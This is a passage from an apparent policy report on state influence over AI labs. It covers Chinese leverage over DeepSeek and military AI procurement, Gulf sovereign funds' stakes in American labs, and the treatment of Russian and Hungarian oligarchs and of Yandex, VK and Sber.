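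The state's main leverage over DeepSeek comes from powers it would keep even if it sold every state-owned share. AsiaOne reports that DeepSeek has begun preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, and the securities regulator can delay or block a listing. First-round investors are locked in for five years unless the lab lists sooner, so the regulator also affects when Tencent and CATL can get their money out. Other officials influence which foreign chips the lab may buy, which state-owned customers use its models and whether its researchers may travel abroad.

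But the terms also show Liang's strength. He raised more than 150 billion yuan in two rounds, including some of his own money, while keeping control, and he told investors that he cared more about AGI than about short-term profit. A government that wanted to run the lab through its shares would probably not have accepted these terms. For now, Beijing seems content to let a founder it trusts make the technical decisions, and Hymans's findings on political meddling in nuclear programmes suggest that this is sensible. Liang might be less secure after building an AGI, because in the game-theory models a strong ruler robs the owner of a very productive company who can't defend himself.

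### What the army buys

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military work. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Officials now use the term less in public, though their aims seem unchanged.

The best public data on AI purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They counted a wide range of products as AI-related, from language models to drones, logistics systems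 and virtual-reality training.

In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more and sorted them by what each disclosed about its ownership.

| Kind of supplier | Number with two or more contracts | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
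| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The old defence industry still gets most of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radar and military electronics, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company. Among companies without declared state ownership, only iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition business, won at least 20. But together these companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010.

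The companies reporting no state ownership include Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA a combat drone and has received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The finding is therefore good evidence that the PLA buys from many new suppliers, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them are independent.

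The contracts also look more like ordinary business than compulsory service. At least 3,789 organisations bid for them, and state-owned companies won 63% of the time when their bids were listed, compared with 61% for the others. The notices list only the three best bids, so the true success rates are lower. Winners can expect subsidies, prestige and access to more profitable contracts that the PLA doesn't advertise. If companies compete to serve the military, the state rarely has to order them to, and a legal right to refuse would change little.

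The 2,090 notices that state a value total $535.5 million over two years, a small sum compared with China's military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The sample lacks classified contracts and most notices from the first four months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues don't claim that it represents all of the PLA's AI purchases, and they can't tell whether military-civil fusion caused the pattern or whether private technology companies became better at AI.

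### DeepSeek in uniform

Most of the companies in the CSET study are not frontier labs. Evidence about frontier labs comes from requests for proposals, in which a military unit describes what it wants to buy. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translating, drafting documents and analyzing flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". These requests show that military units wanted the systems, but not whether anyone delivered them or whether they worked.

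*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that named DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi computer maker that builds its machines around Huawei chips. DeepSeek didn't have to take part, because anyone can build on its published model weights.

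According to Cheung and Lau, researchers at an artillery academy warned that one DeepSeek model was too large for small drones and that a more compact one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Police forces were testing DeepSeek for video surveillance but mostly used it to draft documents.

An unnamed American official went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this went beyond open access to its models (Taipei Times, 2025). The official also counted more than 150 mentions of the company in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry, but Reuters couldn't verify that figure, according to Pakistan Today's *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. Even if the figure is correct, the mentions are weak evidence for the accusation, since a contractor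 can name a model without contacting its maker.

China's defence ministry called the report "slander and smear", according to Jiang's *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (2025). Another report described a White House memo that accused Alibaba of supporting Chinese military operations against American targets and handing over customer data. Alibaba told AFP in November 2025 that this report was "completely false" (AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025)).

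Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, which had included Tencent since 2025. Both companies rejected the listing, and Alibaba said it was not a military company "nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy", according to the state-run Global Times' *Alibaba, Baidu reject 'baseless' Pentagon list of military-related firms* (2026). Alibaba then sued the Pentagon in California. Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, explains that Congress wanted the list to include companies that contribute to China's defence industry as well as those its military controls. A company can therefore belong on the list and still make its own decisions.

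The denials are some evidence, because a company that lies to an American court takes a real risk. But they are not conclusive, because the secrecy duty in China's National Intelligence Law would require a company that had helped to deny it or say nothing.

For AGI, the publication of weights matters more than any contract found so far. As long as Chinese labs publish their best models, the PLA can use them without asking, and so can everyone else. McFaul and Bresnick believe that China's most capable models come from commercial labs, not the government. If those labs stopped publishing as their systems became more dangerous, the PLA would have to buy, request or seize the models it now downloads, and the labs' willingness to cooperate would become important.

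### Party-state capitalism and its critics

The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai call the system behind these records "party-state capitalism". In ordinary state capitalism, they argue, a government owns or steers companies mainly to make the economy grow, whereas under Xi the party has put its political survival first. It has put units inside private companies, spread state investment far beyond state-owned ones and come to expect political loyalty from business owners. On this account, whether a Chinese AI company is private or state-owned matters little, because the party can influence both kinds.

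Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large Chinese companies, private or state-owned, succeed by staying close to people in political power and receiving their favours. A company can also influence a province's officials if the province depends on it for jobs and taxes.

The main objection to such accounts is that they treat the state as a single actor. An older school of research, which began with Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg in the 1980s, describes Chinese government as fragmented. Ministries, provinces and state-owned companies have their own budgets and ambitions, and they bargain with each other over policies that look uniform from outside. Chen's account of technology investment fits this description, since the money flows through national funds, local vehicles, state-owned companies and privately managed funds. China Mobile and China Telecom compete for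 the same customers, and both bought into DeepSeek. A lab can sometimes use one part of the state against another when their aims differ, as when Hangzhou's officials want a local champion, the internet regulator wants compliant chatbots and the PLA wants better drones.

The objection is convincing for everyday decisions about investment, customers and permits. It is less convincing for matters that Xi has taken charge of personally, because a provincial governor who gains from a company's independence is unlikely to defend it against the party leader. AGI would probably become such a matter once senior officials believed it was close, so a lab could lose its current room to bargain when it needed it most. Until then, competition between officials also creates a safety risk, because several agencies might each obtain a copy of a powerful model, with none clearly responsible for its safety.

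### Instructions that nobody writes down

Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 Chinese economic planners privately told the AI developers ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI to get official permission before taking American money. Outsiders know this only because someone told a journalist. A company register would show only that these companies had no new American shareholders, which could also happen if American investors had lost interest.

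Many of the state's most effective instructions probably come in a telephone call, a remark at a meeting or an invitation to "drink tea" with the police. A founder who can guess what officials want may not need to be told. Shareholder registers leave out private voting agreements, and AsiaOne notes that the filings on DeepSeek don't specify what rights came with the shares. Companies don't release the minutes of party committees or of boards with a state director.

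The records can also make state control look tighter than it is. A party branch that organises film evenings counts the same in the statistics as one that passes on orders, and a provincial fund that invests only for profit still counts as state capital. Interviews with former employees could help distinguish these cases, but those still in China take a serious risk if they talk.

These records might not show the decision that matters most for AGI. If an official asked a lab for a copy of its model weights and the lab agreed, an engineer could copy the files in an afternoon, and the lab's shareholders, board and army contracts would stay the same.

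## Gulf state investment in American AI companies

The Gulf monarchies have no frontier lab of their own, so they have bought shares in American labs. They have no legal authority over those labs, whereas China's state funds invest in labs that the Chinese government can also regulate or close. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are all closed autocracies on V-Dem's scale. If their shares gave them a say in how a lab used AGI, an autocracy could gain some control of an AGI that it could not have built.

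### Who has bought what

The main Emirati buyer is MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor. It owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a state or its ruling family. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns HUMAIN, an AI company that has invested in xAI. Kingdom Holding, the company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, has also invested in xAI.

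| Lab | Date | Gulf investors | Deal | Their own part | Share bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2024 | Mubadala (UAE) | Resale of shares held by the bankrupt exchange FTX | About $500 million | Roughly 3% |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion round | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | MGX, QIA | $30 billion round | MGX: hundreds of millions | MGX: under 0.3% |
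| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX, QIA | $65 billion round | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI | 2025 | MGX | Round at a $300 billion valuation | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | MGX | $6.6 billion sale of employees' shares | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX | $122 billion round | Part of about $10 billion | Under 1.2% |
| xAI | December 2024 | QIA, Kingdom Holding, Oman's state fund | $6 billion round | Unpublished | Unpublished |
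| xAI | September 2025 | QIA, Kingdom Holding | Round of over $10 billion | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| xAI | January–February 2026 | QIA, MGX, HUMAIN | $20 billion round | HUMAIN: $3 billion | HUMAIN: 0.24% of SpaceX |

None of the investors has announced a board seat, special voting rights or rights to information at any of the three labs.

Two of the percentages are upper limits. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $1 billion would have bought only 0.26% of Anthropic at its announced valuation of $380 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that MGX was one of five firms leading a portion of OpenAI's funding round worth about $10 billion. That whole portion was worth 1.2% of the company.

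xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, so its investors now own shares in the combined company. EnterpriseAM gives Bloomberg's estimate of HUMAIN's share. Kingdom Holding and Alwaleed's private office together hold 0.63%. The xAI deal of September 2025 is the least certain entry in the table, because it rests on one anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025).

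Company announcements can also be incomplete. Anthropic (2026) named MGX among the significant investors in its May round but left out QIA. On the same day, QIA (2026) announced that it had joined the round, its third Anthropic round in a row.

### Who controls the funds

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chairs MGX, is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the Emirates' national security adviser (Quartz, 2026), and a brother of the country's president. MGX's founding backers were Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an AI company that Tahnoon also chairs. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Saudi fund and HUMAIN. QIA's chairman is the governor of Qatar's central bank and a member of the ruling Al Thani family.

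Ontario's teachers' pension plan and QIA both invested in Anthropic in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The pension plan's managers must invest for the benefit of teachers, who could sue them for using the money to serve someone else. Nobody in Abu Dhabi could bring such a case against Tahnoon. He could accept a lower return in exchange for chips, access to a model or a favour from Washington, and his other job gives him reasons to want all three.

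MGX may still behave mostly like an ordinary investor. It employs venture-capital veterans in New York, and its investment chief told Bloomberg that OpenAI is strong with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics (Semafor). But a ruler who wanted access to whichever lab reached AGI first would also buy into all three.

Alwaleed is formally a private investor, but the Saudi government detained him for almost three months in 2017 and released him after a financial settlement. The Public Investment Fund later bought about 17% of his company, Kingdom Holding. If the crown prince wanted to use Alwaleed's SpaceX shares, Alwaleed would find it hard to refuse.

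### Amodei's memo

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company, citing national security. On 20 July 2025 Amodei told employees in an internal message that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. The message leaked within days.

Amodei accepted that this would enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and said that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it (Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). The American Bazaar reports that he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" to limit the investors' influence.

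The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts Amodei's willingness to accept Gulf investment with his earlier position that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. These positions are compatible if the shares give investors profits but no influence. Taking the money still makes autocrats richer, as Amodei conceded.

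Amodei's argument that Anthropic needed Gulf money looks weaker in hindsight. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, and MGX's reported contribution was at most about 3% of the February round. Other investors could probably have replaced it. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

### Votes

Formal votes give the Gulf funds almost no power over Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, a company owned by its seven co-founders received 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects three of the seven directors, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

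Suppose a Gulf fund owned 1% of Anthropic, all in voting shares. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in shares without a general vote, and the founders hold a majority of the votes, so the fund would have about 0.7% of the vote. It could buy more shares on the stock market, but the founders would keep their majority.

The other two labs are similarly protected, since a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board and Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes. MGX takes a more active role in TikTok's American business, with a stake of about 15% and a board seat.

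### The next round of money

A fund without voting rights can still refuse to invest again. A lab that expects to need the fund's money next year may try to keep it happy without being asked, for example by staying quiet about human rights in the Gulf or by offering early access to a model.

Anthropic now has less reason to worry about this. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year after September 2026. But its commitments over a longer period total roughly $900 billion, so it may need investors again.

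OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026), so it depends more on private investors. MGX's first fund raised $49 billion for all its investments, equal to 40% of OpenAI's March round. OpenAI (2026) listed no other Gulf investor among the main investors in that round, and the largest backers were Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

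The danger would be greater in a crash, when other investors pull out and oil-rich states still have cash. In 2008 Barclays raised billions of pounds from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi to avoid a bailout by the British government. Its existing shareholders thought the terms were far too generous. A lab facing bankruptcy or nationalisation might make a similar choice, and a Gulf ruler could then ask for access to its models instead of a higher return.

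### Data centres in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Part of it is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project that G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In June, *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE should start running before the end of the year. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN and xAI have agreed to develop 500 megawatts.

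A host government controls the police, the electricity supply and the visas of foreign staff, so it could threaten to shut a data centre down. The smaller the share of a lab's computing power in that country, the less serious the threat. Anthropic's share is small. Its agreements this year with Amazon, Google and Broadcom cover up to 10 gigawatts, twice the planned capacity of the entire Abu Dhabi campus.

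Even a small data centre could expose a model to theft, because running the model requires a copy of its weights on site. A 200-megawatt site running OpenAI's best model would hold the same weights as a site 20 times as large. Encryption and American guards would make theft harder, but the host country's ruler could still send soldiers to seize the site.

The United States has leverage too, because the campus needs American permission to import advanced chips. The Emirates received the campus's first shipment only in May 2026. A ruler who seized the site would lose future shipments, and perhaps American military protection. This deters seizure while each generation of chips is much better than the last, but future shipments would matter less if the installed chips could already run an AGI. Bostrom's proposal to give foreign governments cryptographic keys to a lab's data centres would suit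 the Gulf sites well.

### Business with the president's family

Gulf investors could also influence a lab through the US government. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company related to MGX agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. About $187 million went to Trump family entities. In May, MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token worth one dollar, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. These details come from Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an unsigned dossier based on news reports, so the sums are less certain than those in company announcements.

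The stablecoin payment was valuable to World Liberty because a stablecoin's issuer invests the dollars that back it and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year until the holder redeemed the tokens.

Also in May 2025, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced the AI campus. The Emirates had wanted American chips for years, and Washington had a strategic reason to keep them from buying Huawei's, so the timing does not prove a trade. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

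This route still seems the most worrying of the four, because a president has powers over a lab that no minority shareholder has. He can approve chip exports, award contracts and, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon, try to cut a lab off from its customers. A foreign ruler who had made the president's family richer might get him to use these powers without contacting the lab. The public evidence shows payments and favourable decisions, but no agreement linking them.

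### The case for taking the money

Defenders of these investments can point out that the ownership stakes are small and passive. American companies need enormous sums for data centres, and Hancock quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who calls the Gulf "an external accelerator" for the United States. Gulf rulers with billions invested in American labs also stand to lose if China wins the AI race.

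The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company. Since 2018 it can also review smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology or data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. The committee can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it. In 2023 the committee reportedly made Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in an American AI chip start-up.

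These rules give a Gulf fund a good reason to stay passive, since a stake without any of those rights usually escapes review. But they don't cover a lab's fear of losing its next investor, and export controls govern data centres abroad instead. The president also makes the final decision on whether to block a deal, so the review protects least against a fund that has influence over him. In February 2025 Trump ordered a faster process for investors from allied countries.

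Another defence is that money refused by one lab would go to someone else. This is convincing if the recipient would be an American rival, because MGX already owns shares in all three labs and could put more into the other two. One lab's refusal would do little to reduce Gulf influence over the industry, but a law binding every lab could reduce it.

The claim that the money would go to China is weaker. Some has already gone there, as when Prosperity7 invested in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, in 2024. But Chinese labs lack advanced chips more than they lack cash, as DeepSeek's two large funding rounds in 2026 suggest. A few hundred million dollars from Abu Dhabi would not have bought them chips that American export controls blocked.

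In arguing for worldwide share ownership, Bostrom also claims that powerful foreign shareholders would protect a lab from seizure by its own government. MGX helped lead Anthropic's funding round in the same month that the Pentagon threatened the company, but there is no public sign that MGX took Anthropic's side. It may have done so privately, or it may have cared more about its relationship with the president.

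### Why public silence proves little

Investment records show that a fund bought shares, usually when it bought them, and sometimes how much it paid. They leave out side agreements and anything Tahnoon tells a chief executive in private. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, American rules on large investment managers should make more of the shareholdings public, but they don't require disclosure of private conversations.

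There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has directed how an American lab trains its models or who may use them. This is only slightly reassuring, because both the fund and the lab would want to keep such influence private. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that it has happened, and a 20% chance that it would be public by now if it had. The lack of public evidence should then lower their 10% estimate only to about 8%.

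The chance of exposure depends on what the fund wanted. An order to retrain a model would involve many employees and could leak, as Amodei's memo did within days. A private promise to give Abu Dhabi early access to the next model might involve only two people.

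## Case histories: oligarchs and rulers in Russia and Hungary

In Russia several rich owners have fallen out with the ruler, and in Hungary the ruler who made a group of owners rich is no longer in power. These owners mostly had oil companies, television channels and construction firms, but Russia's government later treated the country's AI developers in a similar way to the Russian owners.

### The bankers of 1996

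In 1995 the Russian government was short of money, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election that the Communists looked likely to win. Under a scheme called loans-for-shares, banks lent the government money that it never intended to repay, and took controlling stakes in oil and metals companies as security. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) describes how the banker who ran an auction shut out other bidders and awarded himself the stake, usually for slightly more than a very low reserve price. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got most of the oil company Yukos for about $300 million. By spring 2004 his group's holdings were worth $24.4 billion.

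A Communist president might have cancelled these deals, so the bankers paid for Yeltsin's campaign and used their television channels to support it. After he won, one of them, Vladimir Potanin, became a first deputy prime minister and another, Boris Berezovsky, joined the Security Council. Berezovsky, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate, claimed that seven bankers controlled half the economy. Guriev and Sonin repeat the claim but call it a "non-academic estimate".

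The bankers soon turned on each other. In 1997 Potanin's consortium won a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest, and the losers used their television channels and newspapers to attack the ministers who had run the sale. Yeltsin owed the bankers his re-election, but he could still remove one from office. He dismissed Berezovsky from the Security Council that November, though he left the bankers' companies alone.

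The best figures on the oligarchs' wealth come from 2003. Guriev and Rachinsky used a World Bank survey that identified the owners of about 1,700 large firms in 45 sectors. The 22 largest private groups controlled 42% of the jobs in those firms and 39% of the sales. Guriev and Sonin later shortened this to 40% of "the economy", which overstates the finding because the survey covered only the largest firms in the largest sectors. However, if an oligarch owned 60% of a firm, the figures include only 60% of its sales, although he could run the whole firm. Counting the whole firm raises the shares to 47% of jobs and 43% of sales.

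Rich owners did restrain the government in some ways, mostly for their own benefit. In 2000 they took over the main business lobby, the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs. Its members joined working groups on banking, courts, taxes and customs, according to The Moscow Times' *Big Eight Out Earn the Government*. Guriev and Rachinsky found that the union pushed hard and successfully for lower taxes, but much less hard for a strong competition authority, which would have helped newcomers. The owner of a private AGI might likewise bargain for protection for his own company without changing anyone else's position.

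### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin in 2000 and moved against television first. Police arrested Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned NTV, a channel critical of the government, and officials offered to drop the charges if he sold his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom. He signed the agreement and left the country. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Russia had used his detention as a bargaining tool.

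On 28 July 2000 Putin met the leading oligarchs and offered them an unwritten deal. If they paid their taxes and did not use their political power against him, he would respect their property and leave the privatisations alone. His implied threat to expropriate them was believable because most voters would have welcomed it. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88% of Russians thought all large fortunes were illegally acquired and 77% wanted to revise the privatisations at least in part.

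Khodorkovsky criticised corruption in Putin's administration at a televised meeting in February 2003 and financed opposition parties. He was also negotiating to sell a large share of Yukos to an American oil company. Guriev and Rachinsky describe such a sale as an obvious way for an oligarch to protect his wealth, because foreign owners are harder for a state to expropriate. But an owner who holds out for a higher price risks losing everything first. An AI founder in a similar country would face the same choice about when to sell as his system improved.

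Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky himself in October. The tax authorities then billed his oil company, Yukos, for sums that eventually exceeded $27 billion, while a court barred it from selling assets to pay them. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which pumped about 60% of Yukos's oil. Baikal Finance Group, an unknown company set up about two weeks earlier, bought it for $9.35 billion, well below the valuation by the government's own bankers. Within days the state oil company Rosneft bought Baikal. Rosneft's chairman was Igor Sechin, a deputy head of Putin's staff.

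A court sentenced Khodorkovsky to nine years in prison in 2005. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft bought most of its remaining assets. Khodorkovsky went abroad after Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

The government argued that Yukos had dodged taxes through shell companies in low-tax regions, and this was partly true. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague cut the damages by a quarter because of Yukos's own conduct. But it found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, and it awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion. Russia fought the award through the Dutch courts until October 2025, when the Supreme Court rejected its last appeal. By then the debt had passed $65 billion with interest, and Russia still refused to pay.

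Twenty-one years after the auction, the shareholders won a claim to money they may never collect, and no court gave them back the oil fields. Even prompt payment would be a poor remedy if a ruler seized an AGI, because the danger comes from what he does with the system while he has it.

### The owners who kept quiet

The Yukos case became famous because it was extreme, and Putin took companies from their owners less often than it suggests. Most of the 22 groups in the 2003 survey never went through anything similar. The steelmakers Alexei Mordashov and Vladimir Lisin kept their companies for decades, as did Potanin. Roman Abramovich sold his oil company to Gazprom in 2005 for $13 billion. By Guriev and Rachinsky's count, the financial crash of 1998 destroyed two of the seven or eight groups belonging to the bankers of 1996 and damaged a third before Putin took office.

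However, the number of seizures is a poor measure of a ruler's control, because one seizure can frighten everybody else. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, the other oligarchs stayed out of national politics and paid when asked. The Kremlin's renovation of a palace near St Petersburg cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Oligarchs paid for it with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each.

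Staying silent did not always protect them either. Investigators put Vladimir Yevtushenkov, another of the 22, under house arrest in September 2014, although he had not challenged Putin. A court transferred his oil company, Bashneft, to the state, and he was released that December. Rosneft bought the company two years later.

Seizures became much more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The government put the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under temporary state management in 2023. Prosecutors also sued Russian owners, arguing that a 1990s privatisation had broken the rules, that the owner had been corrupt, or that he lived abroad. In 2024 the Constitutional Court removed the time limit for corruption claims, so prosecutors can now bring them however old the deal is. In 2025 the state took Moscow's Domodedovo airport and one of the country's largest gold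 miners. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in July 2025 that the state had taken assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles, about $50 billion, in three years.

Many of these owners had no political ambitions. Some simply owned something that the state or a better-connected businessman wanted. In the formal model, a strong ruler robs any owner he doesn't need, and wartime Russia increasingly resembles this.

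### Yandex, VK and Sber

Russia's two main AI developers are Yandex, a privately owned search and taxi company, and Sberbank, a state-owned bank. The state gained power over Yandex in three steps, without openly confiscating it.

| Year | What changed | What the state gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Sberbank received a golden share for a token price | A veto over the sale of more than 25% of Yandex |
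| 2019 | A new "public interest foundation" took over the golden share | A say, through the foundation, over stakes of 10% or more and transfers of key technology and user data; two board seats |
| 2024 | The Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian buyers | Removal of the foreign parent and its mostly foreign shareholders |

The 2019 foundation was a compromise. A member of parliament had proposed a law that would have limited foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's share price collapsed. Yandex offered the foundation instead, and he withdrew the bill. Universities and business associations appointed most of its board, so the state did not command it directly, but few of them could safely defy the Kremlin. In some circumstances the foundation could also temporarily replace the head of Yandex's main Russian company.

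The war ended the compromise. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, resigned as chief executive in 2022 after the European Union sanctioned him. In July 2024 the company's Dutch parent, which became Nebius, finished selling everything except some foreign businesses for 475 billion roubles, about $5 billion. The price was about half the market value because Russia forced companies from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a steep discount. The buyers were Yandex managers and Russian investors, including a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil.

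Bostrom hopes that foreign shareholders would protect an AI company from its host government. Yandex had a Dutch parent, a Nasdaq listing and thousands of foreign investors, but these did not protect it once Russia no longer cared about its reputation with investors abroad. They may have helped before then. For over a decade the government settled for veto powers over the company, at a time when it wanted foreign investment and Yandex's engineers could easily leave.

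VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, lost its independence sooner. In late 2021 the insurer Sogaz and companies in the Gazprom group took over a holding company with about 57% of VK's votes but only a small part of its capital. Sogaz has ties to Yuri Kovalchuk, a banker close to Putin. Vladimir Kiriyenko, the son of a senior Kremlin official, became VK's chief executive. VK later built Max, a messaging app that sellers have had to install on new phones since September 2025. Regulators also restricted calls on foreign apps. A state can thus use a company with private shareholders for surveillance and censorship without buying it outright.

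The state clearly controls Sber. It owns half the shares plus one, and the chief executive, Herman Gref, was a minister in Putin's government. Sber helped to draft Russia's national AI strategy in 2019 and sells its own chatbot, GigaChat. Having a state-owned developer makes it less risky for Putin to punish a private one, because he wouldn't lose all domestic AI if Yandex's engineers left.

Neither Yandex nor Sber is near the frontier in December 2026. Both have had trouble buying advanced chips since 2022, and both have relied on Chinese work. Yandex started training one of its main 2025 models from weights that Alibaba had published. In November 2025 Sber published a 702-billion-parameter model that it said it had trained from scratch, but the design was very close to DeepSeek's. Hymans's findings on political meddling in nuclear programmes suggest that Yandex should do better work than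 Sber, but Russia isn't a fair test because the state has interfered with Yandex too.

### Owners made by the government in Hungary

Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, largely created his own oligarchs, whereas Putin inherited his first ones. *Hungary's Half-Turn* (Szombati 2026) describes how farmland, banks, energy companies, media and construction passed to a small circle of loyal owners. Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter from Orbán's home village, became Hungary's richest man through public contracts and state concessions. Little of this broke the law, because the government kept changing the law. András Lánczi, a thinker close to Orbán's party, told the *Financial Times* that making certain entrepreneurs rich was government policy.

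These owners had very little independence. Lajos Simicska, an earlier favourite, had been Orbán's friend since school and the party's treasurer. After he broke with Orbán in February 2015, his construction business lost its state contracts, and he sold his companies after Orbán won again in 2018. In November 2018 Mészáros and other friendly owners gave more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation without payment. People don't normally give away profitable property, so they had probably been holding it for someone else.

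In April 2026 Hungarians voted Orbán out. He conceded within hours, although V-Dem had classed the country as an electoral autocracy the year before. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had promised to recover stolen public wealth, and parliament set up an office that can investigate and prosecute corruption and take cases away from ordinary prosecutors. Its head, the political scientist Anna Unger, estimates that 20 trillion to 60 trillion forints (roughly $60 billion to $180 billion) may have been stolen (Budai 2026, *Unger Anna szerint 20–60 ezer milliárd forint lehet az ellopott közvagyon*). Yet Szombati reports that Unger would be pleased to recover 10 billion forints, 0.05% of her low estimate, and expects no final verdicts within her six-year term.

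Magyar's government moved quickly where it could act as a customer or regulator. Within 120 days it had stripped Mészáros of a motorway concession and taken back assets that Orbán's party had moved to friendly foundations. But the owners remain very rich. Novinky's *Orbánův oligarcha Lőrinc Mészáros musel vrátit státu 150 milionů* (2026) reports that Mészáros had to repay the state 150 million koruna (about $7 million), which is 0.14% of the 107 billion koruna it estimates he is worth. Portfolio.hu's *Végre elárulta Mészáros Lőrinc, mi lesz hatalmas cégbirodalmával a Fidesz veresége után* (2026) reports that in September he told his employees that his group was willing to work with the new government and had not had to dismiss anyone in five months.

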